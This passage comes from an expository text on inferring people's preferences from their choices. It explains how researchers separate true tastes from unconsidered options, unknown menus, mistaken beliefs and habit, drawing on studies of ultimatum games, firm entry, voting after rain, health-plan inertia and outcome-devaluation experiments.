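The design is also weaker than the church experiment, because the new rule applied to everybody at once. The drop was so sudden that it is hard to doubt the rule caused it, but publicity changed along with the penalty. The city had just made an example of 30 countries by removing their plates, and some diplomats may have been more worried about embarrassment than losing a parking space.

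### Options a person never considers

Someone can have an option and never compare it with the others. Economists call the options she does compare her consideration set. A diner who goes straight to the vegetarian counter every day may have nothing against meat, but making meat available won't change her lunch if she doesn't look at what else is served.

*What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how price changes can be used to test whether people consider the alternatives to their usual choice. If a diner compares her usual dish with the meat every day, and a dollar matters equally to her on either dish, only the price difference affects her choice. Making her usual dish $1 more expensive then has the same effect as making the meat $1 cheaper. But if she looks at the meat only when her usual dish seems expensive, a change in the price of her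 usual dish will have more effect than an equal change in the price of the meat.

The table gives an invented example. The inattentive diner compares the dishes on 20% of days, or on 30% if the vegetarian dish costs $1 more. When she compares them at today's prices, she is equally likely to choose either.

| Prices | Meat lunches if she always compares | Meat lunches if she often doesn't look |
| --- | --- | --- |
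| Today's | 10% | 10% |
| Meat $1 cheaper | 15.5% | 12.4% |
| Vegetarian dish $1 dearer | 15.5% | 18.7% |

For very small price changes, the size of the asymmetry shows how strongly the price of her usual dish affects her attention. Let s_m and s_v be the shares of meat and vegetarian lunches, p_m and p_v their prices, and μ the probability that she compares the dishes. Then

∂s_m/∂p_v − ∂s_v/∂p_m = s_m × ∂(log μ)/∂p_v

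The left side is zero if she always compares. Finding μ itself, and not just its rate of change, requires another assumption, such as that she would certainly compare if her usual dish became extremely expensive.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method in a laboratory, where people chose from known subsets of ten goods. It accurately estimated, from the choices alone, how often each good had been available. The result also shows that the method treats a good that wasn't on offer like one that a buyer overlooked, so an analyst who finds an asymmetry still has to check whether the person could have had the other option.

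Symmetric responses don't prove full consideration either. A diner who never looks at the meat counter, whatever the prices, produces no asymmetry.

The distinction matters for policy. More than 90% of people in Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme, stay in their plan from year to year. If they stay because switching is a nuisance, moving them to a cheaper plan by default will do little good, and a model that assumes they consider every plan predicts that they will opt out. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that many weren't paying attention. They found that moving everyone by default would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

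### When nobody recorded the menu

Often an observer knows what people chose but not what they could have chosen. Suppose a canteen offers a meat dish and a vegetarian dish, each customer prefers one of them, and 10% take the meat. If the meat may have sold out before some customers chose, anywhere from 10% to 100% could prefer it.

Even partial knowledge of which dishes were available can narrow the estimate a lot. If 80% of customers could choose either dish, and 70% of all customers had that choice and took the vegetarian one, those 70% must prefer it, so between 10% and 30% of all customers prefer meat. If the observer also assumes that customers who prefer meat were as likely as anyone else to find it available, the share is exactly 12.5%. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, customers who prefer meat tend to come late.

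*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) covers the general case. If nothing is known about the menus, almost any set of choices fits at least one distribution of preferences, and usually many. Under several kinds of partial knowledge about the menus, a finite list of linear inequalities describes every distribution that fits, so a computer can compute the full range.

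In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an AI adviser that may misread a menu before recommending something from it. They assume that if the adviser considers an item, it still considers that item when more are added to the menu. If it recommends soup from the shorter menu and curry from the longer one, it must rank curry above soup, because it considered both the second time. Its recommendations may not reveal how it ranks other pairs, so an adviser whose every recommendation suits the user may still have preferences that differ from the user's.

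### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Engineers want machines to learn rules, such as where a robot must not go, by watching people. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward function and look for the rules that make the demonstrations most probable. For N independent demonstrations, and a set of rules C that none of them breaks,

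P(demonstrations | C) = (product of exp(R) over the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

Here R is the total reward of a path, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all paths the rules allow. Banning a path that nobody took lowers Z(C), which makes the observed paths more probable. Without some limit on what can be banned, the best-fitting explanation is always that everything people didn't do is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry therefore add one rule at a time, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had first estimated the rewards from walks without the obstacle, so they were in effect comparing behaviour before and after one limit changed. The program correctly identified the middle of the floor as blocked, but it also marked three open squares as forbidden.

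The method reports a preference as a rule when the assumed reward function understates the preference. For example, if a program observes a diner who eats only vegetarian lunches, and uses Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, it will infer a ban on meat whenever the assumed rewards predict less than about 90% vegetarian lunches. If the prediction is that low only because the rewards understate her dislike of meat, the ban doesn't exist. If the assumed rewards predict 95%, the program will miss a real ban, because adding the ban would barely improve the prediction. A single meat lunch rules out the ban, so the program can't detect a rule that people sometimes break.

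Later researchers still assume that rewards are known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so methods generally assume that the rewards are observable. The basic method in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption. The maximum-entropy model, also described in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), doesn't remove the ambiguity, because under it people would almost never take an allowed path with a large enough penalty.

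### When a constraint has shaped the value

Removing a constraint may leave a person's behaviour unchanged because the constraint has already changed what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argues that people living in lasting poverty or oppression may stop wishing for a better life when they have little hope of one, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have what they need.

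Suppose a diner couldn't afford meat for ten years and came to find it disgusting. When the price falls, she keeps taking the vegetarian dish. The observer can conclude that money no longer keeps her from meat, but not that she would have avoided it if she had always been able to afford it. To investigate that, the observer could compare people who were short of money for different lengths of time, for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Following her for longer and giving her chances to try meat would also help, since her aversion might fade.

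Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, especially those from countries with little corruption. A study of only their first months would have overstated how firm their good behaviour was. The increase could mean that standards formed under enforcement at home were wearing off, or that newcomers took time to discover that nobody would punish them. Telling diplomats on their first day that they were immune would have helped to separate these explanations.

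If the diner still avoids meat after several years of being able to afford it, the observer has good reason to say she now dislikes it. Whether the dislike should count for less because poverty produced it is a normative question. Giving the dislike full weight could excuse that poverty, but ignoring it would mean serving her food that disgusts her.

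## Testing whether ignorance or false belief explains it

Restoring an option won't change what someone does if she doesn't know she has it. Even when she knows all her options, her choice depends on what she expects to result from each. A selfish person with one set of expectations can therefore act exactly like a fair-minded person with another.

### Why people offer half

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives K dollars and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that many people prefer fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses six imaginary proposers to show that this conclusion doesn't follow.

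Let x be the share she offers. If the responder accepts, a selfish proposer's utility is her own payoff, (1 − x)K. A fair-minded proposer's utility is the product of the two payoffs, x(1 − x)K², which is largest when they are equal. A refusal is worth zero to either proposer, so each maximises her utility from an accepted offer multiplied by q, the probability she gives to acceptance. She holds one of three beliefs about q:

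- Optimistic: q = ½ + x, reaching certainty at an offer of half.
- Intermediate: q = x / (1 − x), also reaching certainty at half.
- Pessimistic: q = x, so that only an offer of everything is certain to succeed.

The table shows what each proposer maximises, leaving out constant factors, and the offer she makes. The expressions hold for offers up to half, or for any offer if the proposer is pessimistic.

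| Belief | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | (1 − x)(½ + x): offers K/4 | x(1 − x)(½ + x): offers K/2 |
| Intermediate | x: offers K/2 | x²: offers K/2 |
| Pessimistic | x(1 − x): offers K/2 | x²(1 − x): offers 2K/3 |

The selfish optimist's expression equals ½ + x/2 − x², which peaks at a quarter. With the intermediate belief, each extra dollar offered raises the chance of acceptance just enough to make a higher offer worthwhile, until acceptance is certain at half. Beyond that point, a selfish proposer would give up money without making acceptance more likely, and a fair-minded one would make the payoffs less equal. The fair-minded pessimist's expression has slope 2x − 3x², which is zero at two thirds. She offers more than half to avoid a refusal that would hurt both players.

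Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who knew a proposer's belief as well as her offer could identify her motive if she was optimistic or pessimistic, but not if her belief was intermediate, because both motives then lead to the same offer.

### Assuming that people are right

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations. Under that assumption, an offer of half would be evidence of fairness if responders really behaved as the optimist thinks.

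Manski finds the assumption implausible in most cases, because people who want to know the true probabilities face the same difficulties as the economists studying them. A school leaver deciding whether to go to college can ask what older friends and relatives earn, but can't observe what those people would have earned if they had chosen differently. Labour economists disagree about the financial benefit of education, so Manski doubts that teenagers have estimated it correctly. Even if people reason perfectly from what they know, the analyst has to guess what they know. Manski describes one study that assumed students expect to earn the average income of earlier graduates in their subject, and another that assumed they know how income depends on their own ability.

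A wrong assumption about what people know can make them seem indifferent to something they care about. Suppose college adds $20,000 a year to the income of more able students and nothing to that of the rest, but students know only the average gain of $10,000. The two groups will enrol at the same rate if they are otherwise alike. An economist who assumes that students know the gain for someone of their own ability will see that an extra $20,000 a year has no effect on enrolment, and may conclude that students don't care about money. Manski proved that this mistake is possible in a simple model of education choices.

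Something similar seems to happen with smokers. According to *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014), adult smokers give less weight to their smoking and health when estimating their chances of survival than mortality data justify. When the analysis uses their own estimates instead of assuming their beliefs are correct, it finds that they care more about their health and look further ahead.

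The error can also be an overestimate of how much people care. In *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025) reanalysed data on car purchases and found that an earlier study had overestimated how much buyers care about fuel costs because it assumed they were fully informed. Most buyers seemed to predict those costs from either a car's fuel efficiency or its fuel type, but rarely both. Estimating this from purchases required data on every fact buyers might have used.

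Assuming that people's beliefs are correct is more reasonable when they have had time to learn. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, reports that after Britain deregulated its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely in the first year and became very stable after three years, although demand and costs barely changed. An observer who treated the early bids as well informed would have misread what the firms were trying to do.

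### Asking people what they expect

Manski proposes asking people for probabilities and using their answers in place of an assumption. Economists long resisted this on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the evidence behind this principle and found little beyond some disappointing results with verbal questions in the 1950s and early 1960s.

Verbal answers are hard to compare because one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely". Percentages have a common scale, and an analyst can check whether someone's answers are consistent. Manski reports that people answer questions asking for percentages as willingly as verbal ones and use the whole scale from 0 to 100, typically rounding to the nearest 5.

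People's reported beliefs also help to predict their behaviour, even if those beliefs aren't exact. Manski cites work by Thomas Juster in the 1960s, in which consumers' stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers did. In *Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests*, Gan, Gong and colleagues (2004) found that a model of saving in old age predicted people's later wealth better using their own beliefs about survival than using standard life tables.

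Reported beliefs are also limited to the conditions in which people reported them. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, point out that analysts predicting the effects of a new policy hold beliefs fixed unless they also model how people form them. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because it shows how beliefs change with circumstances. But Bonhomme and Denis (2024) note that an analyst with such data still has to assume that people would continue to act on their beliefs in the same way.

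### Measuring beliefs and fairness together

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a representative sample of Dutch adults play the ultimatum game, 377 as proposers and 335 as responders. Each pair divided 1,000 points, worth €10. Proposers chose from eight splits, none of them exactly equal. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept. After choosing, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer.

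Of the proposers, 39% offered 450 points and 53% offered 550. The responders' answers show that 93% would have accepted 450, but only 32% would have accepted 300. A selfish proposer who knew these rates would expect about 513 points from offering 450 and 222 from offering 300, so self-interest alone would be a good reason not to offer far less than half.

But the proposers didn't know these rates. After correcting for errors in the answers, Bellemare and colleagues estimated that a typical proposer in their baseline group expected about 54% of people to accept 450 and 42% to accept 300. (Beliefs didn't differ significantly between social groups.) With those beliefs, a selfish proposer would expect 299 points from offering 450 and 293 from offering 300, so she would have almost no reason to make the higher offer. The near-even offers are therefore much better evidence of fairness than they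 would be if proposers had known the true rates.

Bellemare and colleagues could check this conclusion because they had randomly assigned other participants to a dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse. A dictator doesn't have to guess how the recipient will respond, so a selfish one gives nothing, whatever her beliefs. The table compares what dictators gave with the predictions of two models fitted only to the ultimatum game.

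| Gift in the dictator game | Actual share | Predicted using measured beliefs | Predicted assuming correct beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 450 points | 51.1% | 44.2% | Almost none |

The model that assumed correct beliefs had treated fair-minded people as selfish people who feared a refusal.

The average results combine people with different motives. The model with measured beliefs predicts that young, highly educated people and older, less educated people both make mostly near-even offers in the ultimatum game. But the young, educated group gives less in the dictator game. This group seems to make fair offers mainly because it expects low ones to be rejected, while the older group makes them because it dislikes inequality.

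The belief questions are the weak point. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would refuse it. The two versions should give the same acceptance rates, but for an offer of 300 points they differed by an estimated 22 percentage points. The researchers assumed that the beliefs people acted on lay halfway between, which can't be checked from the answers. People might also have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify the offers they had just made. Asking about beliefs first would avoid that but might influence the offers, so a future experiment could randomise the order. The accurate predictions for the dictator game are some reassurance that these problems didn't distort the main result.

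Using a dictator game has its own drawback, because researchers must assume that removing the recipient's power to refuse affects only what the proposer has to guess. Some people may feel more responsible for a recipient who can't protect himself, and would then be more generous as dictators than as proposers. Outside the laboratory, researchers also often can't take away the other person's power to respond.

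### Giving people the facts

Researchers can also give randomly chosen people accurate information and see whether they act differently. The letters telling some Bavarian church members that there would be no audits were an experiment of this kind.

Suppose 60% of a canteen's diners know about the meat counter on days without a sign and 90% know on days with one, and the share who eat meat rises from 20% to 35%. If the sign affects lunches only by telling people about the counter, the 15-point rise comes from the 30% of diners who learned about it. So ignorance had been keeping half of them (15/30) from eating meat. To calculate this, the observer has to ask diners what they know. Otherwise, a small rise could mean that few diners wanted meat or that few had noticed the sign.

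Telling proposers how responders behave doesn't always separate selfish proposers from fair-minded ones, even if they all believe it. If responders behaved as Manski's optimist expects, selfish proposers who were told this would all offer a quarter, and fair-minded ones would all offer half. But in the Dutch experiment, a proposer who knew the true acceptance rates would offer 450 points whether they were selfish or maximised the product of the payoffs. An experimenter can work out beforehand from the responders' answers whether the offers would coincide, and if so, use a dictator game instead.

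A more basic objection is that information can change what people value. A film about slaughterhouses shows a diner how the canteen gets its meat, but it may also make her care about animals for the first time. If she then stops eating meat, the observer can't conclude that she already cared and only lacked the facts. Plain facts about price or availability are less likely to change people's values.

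If a message changes behaviour only by correcting beliefs, people who already knew the facts should not respond to it. If they do, the message is probably working as a reminder or an appeal. People who were wrong in opposite directions should also respond in opposite directions. For instance, a selfish proposer who thought that nearly everyone accepts low offers should raise her offer when she hears the true acceptance rates, and one who thought that only very generous offers succeed should lower hers. If both raise their offers, the message may have made them think about fairness.

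Some people avoid information on purpose, for example when it might make them feel obliged to give. Their ignorance is then partly a result of their values. Giving them the facts shows what they would do if they knew, but offering the facts first and recording who declines also shows who preferred not to know.

### Inferring beliefs and values from choices alone

Sometimes an observer has only old records and cannot ask questions or run an experiment. The observer can still infer both beliefs and values from the recorded choices, but only by making assumptions that limit how each can vary.

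Aguirregabiria describes a puzzle from the early years of fast food in Britain. McDonald's decisions about whether to open another store in an area depended on how many Burger King already had there, but Burger King's decisions hardly depended on how many McDonald's had. Since the two chains sell similar food, Burger King should have cared about the competition. Either competition did it little harm, or its managers misjudged what McDonald's would do.

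*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) shows how to separate these explanations. An earlier version of the paper gives the two assumptions this required. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that McDonald's existing stores affect Burger King's profits only through what McDonald's does next. The second is that Burger King's beliefs are correct in areas near those stores, although they can be wrong elsewhere.

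A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a new Burger King is worth a if McDonald's doesn't open nearby and a − d if it does. If Burger King's managers think that McDonald's will open with probability b, the store is worth

a − d × b

to them. Their choices reveal this total, on the softmax rule. In two areas near existing McDonald's stores, McDonald's opens with probabilities of 70% and 90%, and Burger King's choices imply that a store is worth 1.6 and 1.2. Since the managers' beliefs are correct there, a must be 3 and d must be 2. In a more distant area, McDonald's opens with probability 40%, which would make a store worth 2.2. If Burger King's choices there imply a value of 2.8, its managers must think the probability is only 10%.

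The exclusion restriction can also be used to test whether beliefs are correct in all three areas. If they were, the same a and d would fit all three, but here they don't.

Using the full version of this method, Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reports that assuming unbiased beliefs would have meant substantially underestimating how much competition reduces profits. The same mistake occurs in the schooling example, where students who misjudge their prospects seem not to care about money. The conclusion depends on Burger King having been right about areas near McDonald's stores, which its choices alone can't establish.

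An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, study people who misjudge how their own circumstances will change. If a decision problem has a final period, An and colleagues assume that people's rewards and beliefs stay the same over time, so choices change only because the end is getting closer. A woman who works partly because she expects it to raise her household's later income has less reason to work as fewer years remain. An observer can infer what she expects from how her choices change. If the problem has no final period, the observer needs another variable that affects her rewards linearly and whose future she has correct beliefs about. In both cases, An and colleagues also assume that the observer knows her discount factor and the distribution of the random part of her choices.

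An and colleagues applied the method to American women's decisions about paid work. Low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising, and high-income households were too pessimistic about it falling. They estimated that with correct beliefs, women on low and middle incomes would be more likely to work and women on high incomes less likely. An observer who assumed the women's beliefs were correct could have mistaken the effects of these errors for differences in how much the women wanted to work.

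The method assumes that people don't learn from experience, although they often do. A woman who gradually discovers how work affects her household's income will also change her choices over time, and an analyst using this method could attribute the change to the approaching end. If she can still be interviewed, asking her at two ages what she expects would show whether her beliefs had changed.

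## Testing whether habit explains it

Earlier choices can also change later ones. A diner who has chosen the vegetarian dish every day for a year may choose it today because she has preferred it all along, or because choosing it yesterday made her more likely to choose it again. The economist James Heckman analysed how to tell these explanations apart in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981).

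### Lasting taste or the last choice

A simple model has a personal term, a, and a past-choice term, ρy:

log odds of a vegetarian lunch today = a + ρy

Here y is 1 if her last lunch was vegetarian and 0 if it was meat. The personal term covers everything about her that stays the same over time, and ρ is how much her last choice affects the current one.

Suppose one diner has a lasting preference (a = 3, ρ = 0) and another has only a habit (a = 0, ρ = 3). After a vegetarian lunch, each has log odds of 3, so each takes the vegetarian dish again with a probability of 95%. If both start with a vegetarian lunch, each has about a 40% chance of choosing 19 more in a row, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a run of 20. They differ only on the day after a meat lunch, when the diner with the lasting preference takes the vegetarian dish with a probability of 95% and the diner with the habit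 takes it with a probability of 50%.

Comparing different people cannot replace waiting for such a break. Suppose half of a canteen's customers choose the vegetarian dish on 90% of days and half on 10%, and yesterday's lunch has no effect on today's choice. Of those who ate vegetarian yesterday, 82% will do so today (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 18% of those who ate meat. This gap arises because yesterday's lunch indicates which kind of customer someone is, but it looks like the effect of a strong habit. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence, as opposed to true state dependence, where the earlier choice itself changes the later one.

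The same problem came up in early research on accidents. Some workers have many accidents, either because they are accident-prone or because one accident makes another more likely. Statisticians tried to tell these explanations apart by counting how many workers had one accident, two accidents and so on. As Heckman recounts, Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that this is impossible without each worker's accident history over time.

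Even a full history can mislead if tastes drift. A diner who goes off meat for a month after an illness will have a long run of vegetarian lunches, which will appear as habit in the model. Even if ρ really is zero, that doesn't show that a diner avoids meat because of her values, since the personal term would also be high for someone who could never afford meat.

### Changing the past choice by accident

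The remedy is to find something that changed a past choice but has no effect on today's options or values. Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2016), in *Habit Formation in Voting*, set out the conditions using a standard model of turnout. A citizen votes if

pB + d − c + ξ > 0

where p is the probability that her vote decides the election, B is how much she cares who wins, d is what voting is worth to her in itself, c is the cost of voting, and ξ is a temporary shock such as bad weather. The shock must be unrelated to the other terms. The last election's shock must also affect this election only through whether she voted last time, which is an exclusion restriction. A shock that people see coming is risky, because they may prepare for it in ways that last.

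Suppose a storm cuts turnout in some towns by 10 percentage points, and at the next election, in good weather, turnout there is still 2 points lower than it would have been. The carry-over is 2/10, or a fifth of the original effect. If the storm also closed a road to the polling station and the road is still closed, some of those 2 points come from a constraint. If the road accounts for 1 point, the carry-over is only a tenth.

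The estimate applies only to people whom the storm kept at home. Those who vote in any weather may have the strongest habits or the strongest sense of duty, but we can't tell which from the storm, because it didn't change whether they voted.

### Canvassing and rain

Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003) used encouragement as the shock in a field experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in *Voting may be habit forming*. Before the November 1998 general election, they randomly assigned 25,200 registered voters either to no contact or to appeals to vote, by post or in person. Those they contacted voted at a higher rate in that election and in local elections a year later. About half of the effect (0.51) carried over to the local elections.

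Fujiwara and colleagues object that the canvassers' appeals to civic duty, the closeness of the race or neighbourhood solidarity may have violated the second condition. A voter who was persuaded by the message about duty could have voted in 1999 because of it, whether or not she had voted in 1998.

Rain can change turnout without giving people a message about voting, so Fujiwara and colleagues used election-day rain to test for habit. They studied American presidential elections from 1952 to 2012 in 3,108 counties. Each millimetre of rain lowered turnout by 0.063 percentage points at that election and by 0.058 points at the next one, four years later. An estimated 93% of the effect carried over. Rain on other days in the two weeks before and after an election had no comparable effect, as expected if rain lowered turnout by keeping people from the polls.

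The estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6, and leaving out the earliest and latest elections lowers the estimate to 0.63. It also depends on allowing each county its own trend in turnout. Without those trends, rain on election day seems to have no effect even on that day's turnout. Fujiwara and colleagues had a good reason to include them, because simpler models showed apparent effects of rain on days when nobody was voting. They found no clear carry-over in midterm elections, but rain generally didn't reduce midterm turnout to begin with.

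The two studies may be compatible, because rain affects whole counties. If a woman stays at home, her neighbours may hear less about voting and become less likely to vote next time. If each extra percentage point of turnout around a person makes her 0.45 percentage points more likely to vote at the next election, an individual carry-over of 0.51 becomes 0.51/(1 − 0.45) = 0.93 for the county. Fujiwara and colleagues did not directly measure this social effect, and chance could also explain the difference between the studies.

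### Why carry-over isn't always habit

Both studies call the carry-over "habit", but they use the word for any effect of voting once on voting again. Voting could have such an effect by changing any term in the model. A first-time voter learns where the polling station is, which lowers the cost of voting next time. She may come to care more about her candidate's success, since other research finds that people think better of a candidate after voting for them. Campaigns may also contact her more often once she has a record of voting.

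Fujiwara and colleagues tested several of these possibilities. The carry-over didn't depend on how close the last election was, as it should if voters were learning that their votes matter. Some election offices remove people who don't vote from the register, but the carry-over was still 0.86 in elections where this didn't happen automatically. If people were learning how to vote, the carry-over should be weaker in counties with older, more experienced voters, but it wasn't. By elimination, they conclude that voting probably increases d, the worth of voting in itself, which includes a sense of civic duty.

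If that is right, the carry-over is partly a change in values. A woman who votes in 2012 because voting in 2008 gave her a sense of duty is acting on a value, even though an accident of the weather helped produce it. This conclusion is tentative because nobody measured the sense of duty and because d also includes the wish to avoid neighbours' disapproval.

Habit, in the narrow sense of a triggered response, is a less likely explanation because it needs repetition, and presidential elections are four years apart. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days.

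### Health plans and orange juice

Economists who study consumers call the tendency to stick with an earlier choice inertia. Benjamin Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American firm that introduced new health plans and required every employee to choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even though premiums had changed considerably. For some employees, one plan had become worse than another no matter how much care they needed, though both covered the same doctors. Most of those in the worse plan stayed in it.

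A lasting taste for the plan can't easily explain this, because the plans differed only in cost. Handel also compared existing employees with new ones, who had no earlier plan to stay in, and found that the new employees' choices fitted the current premiums much better. He estimated that inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year. But the comparison doesn't show whether existing employees kept their plans out of habit, because they hadn't noticed the new premiums, or because comparing plans was too much trouble.

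In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi (2010) studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Households tended to buy the brand they had bought last time. To check whether this was just lasting taste, the economists shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. Shuffling leaves a household's favourite brand unchanged but breaks the link between one purchase and the next. The apparent effect of the last purchase vanished in the shuffled data, so lasting taste did not explain the effect in the original data.

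Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi then tested whether households kept buying the same brand to avoid the effort of search. If so, a shop display for another brand should have weakened inertia, but it didn't. Nor did inertia fade as households gained experience with the brands, as it should have if they were still learning which they liked. The researchers concluded that buying a brand makes a household favour it more. As with voting, the past choice seems to change what people want, and the new preference may persist in a different shop.

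### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a more direct test for habit in the narrow sense. They make the outcome of an act worthless and see whether the act continues, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then feed it pellets until it has had enough, or make it feel sick after eating them. They return it to the lever and count its presses, delivering no pellets so that it can't learn during the test that pressing has become pointless. Rats with moderate training press less once they no longer want the pellets, while rats with long training keep pressing.

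De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that found something similar in people. Those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room, as we would expect if they were eating out of habit.

The test is harder to apply to the diner because her lunch has several outcomes. If she keeps taking the vegetarian dish after hearing the news about the battery-farm stock, she may be acting from habit, but she may also like the taste or want a cheap lunch. Moving the dish to another counter would help separate these explanations. If she stops taking it as soon as she hears the news, that rules out mere routine, though not the kind of habit that is part of a virtue.

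### Five attempts to create a habit

For years, the only evidence that longer training produces habits in people, as it does in rats, came from a brain-imaging experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen of the participants trained on one day and 15 trained over three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the three-day group largely kept pressing.

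De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect. The last two experiments in the table closely copied the one by Tricomi and colleagues.

| Participants | Task | Shorter training | Longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
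| 43 | Press keys to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 64 | Press keys for snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| 51 | Press keys for snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In every experiment, people responded less once the outcome had lost its value, and longer training didn't reliably change this. For example, when the researchers disconnected one of the shock electrodes, participants cut their responses to its signal by 74% on average but hardly changed their responses to the other electrode's signal. In the noise experiment, one comparison suggested that training might matter, but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least.

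Failing to find an effect is informative only if the test had a good chance of finding it. De Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 people per group, which gave them about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues had reported. If the true effect were that large, the chance of both close copies missing it would be about 4% (0.2²). So the original result was probably a fluke or an overestimate, or depended on something the copies lacked, such as the noise and stress of a brain scanner. Participants in the copies also got daily reminders that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, which may have kept them thinking about what they wanted.

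These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants pressed keys for only a few days, compared with the 66 days in the diary study, and attentive people may override a habit when an experimenter has just changed the rules. Some evidence suggests that everyday habits are stronger than those formed in a laboratory. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes a study in which making an if-then plan disrupted a response participants had practised for five days, but the same strategy didn't break smoking habits.

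A positive result can also mislead, because someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have either a strong habit or weak control over an ordinary habit. De Wit and colleagues think weak control may explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often persist in these experiments. Similarly, if a diner takes her usual dish when she is exhausted, her habit may be no stronger than her colleagues'.

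### A phone game that worked

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the test out of the laboratory. Participants installed a game on their phones and could open it at any time to look for gold worth real money. Each visit cost a little gold. After three days for one group and ten days for two others, the game announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless.

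Visits fell by an estimated 88% in the group with short training, and by 77% and 72% in the groups with long training. Longer training therefore made people less responsive, although most visits stopped in all three groups. In a separate check, participants with long training understood the full warehouse as well as the others did, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The result was less clear for individuals. Gera and colleagues gave each person a score, where 1 meant she stopped completely and around 0 meant she carried on as before. The average was 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. The experiment is thus evidence that repetition can create habits in a group of people, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to tell whether a particular person has one.

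*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a newer task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. But the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and they haven't yet checked whether the results match people's habits in daily life.

### A test that almost everyone passes

Shopping records can also be used to test whether any stable preferences could explain a household's purchases. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, applied this test to the breakfast cereal that 2,282 American households bought over two years. In one version of the test, households have preferences over individual products. In another, they care about 23 characteristics, such as sugar, salt and brand, and these also account for the products' prices. Auer ran each version with and without habits, where habits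 mean that past consumption can change how much a household values a product or characteristic now.

| What households care about | Pass with habits | Pass without habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual products | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| Characteristics of products | 54.7% | 52.4% |

The model with preferences and habits for every product is so flexible that hardly any purchases could contradict it, so the 99.6% pass rate is not evidence that nearly everyone has cereal habits. Most households pass even without habits in the model, and that share rises to 99.7% if the test no longer requires them to plan their spending consistently over time.

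The characteristics model is stricter, but mainly about prices. A household that buys two cereals with the same measured characteristics but different prices can fail whether or not it has habits. Allowing for habits in sugar and salt lets 53 more households pass. No household that already passed could then fail, because the model without habits is a special case of the model with them, where habits have zero strength. Allowing habits in all 23 characteristics gives the same pass rate as allowing them only in sugar and salt, so the test can't show which characteristics are habit-forming.

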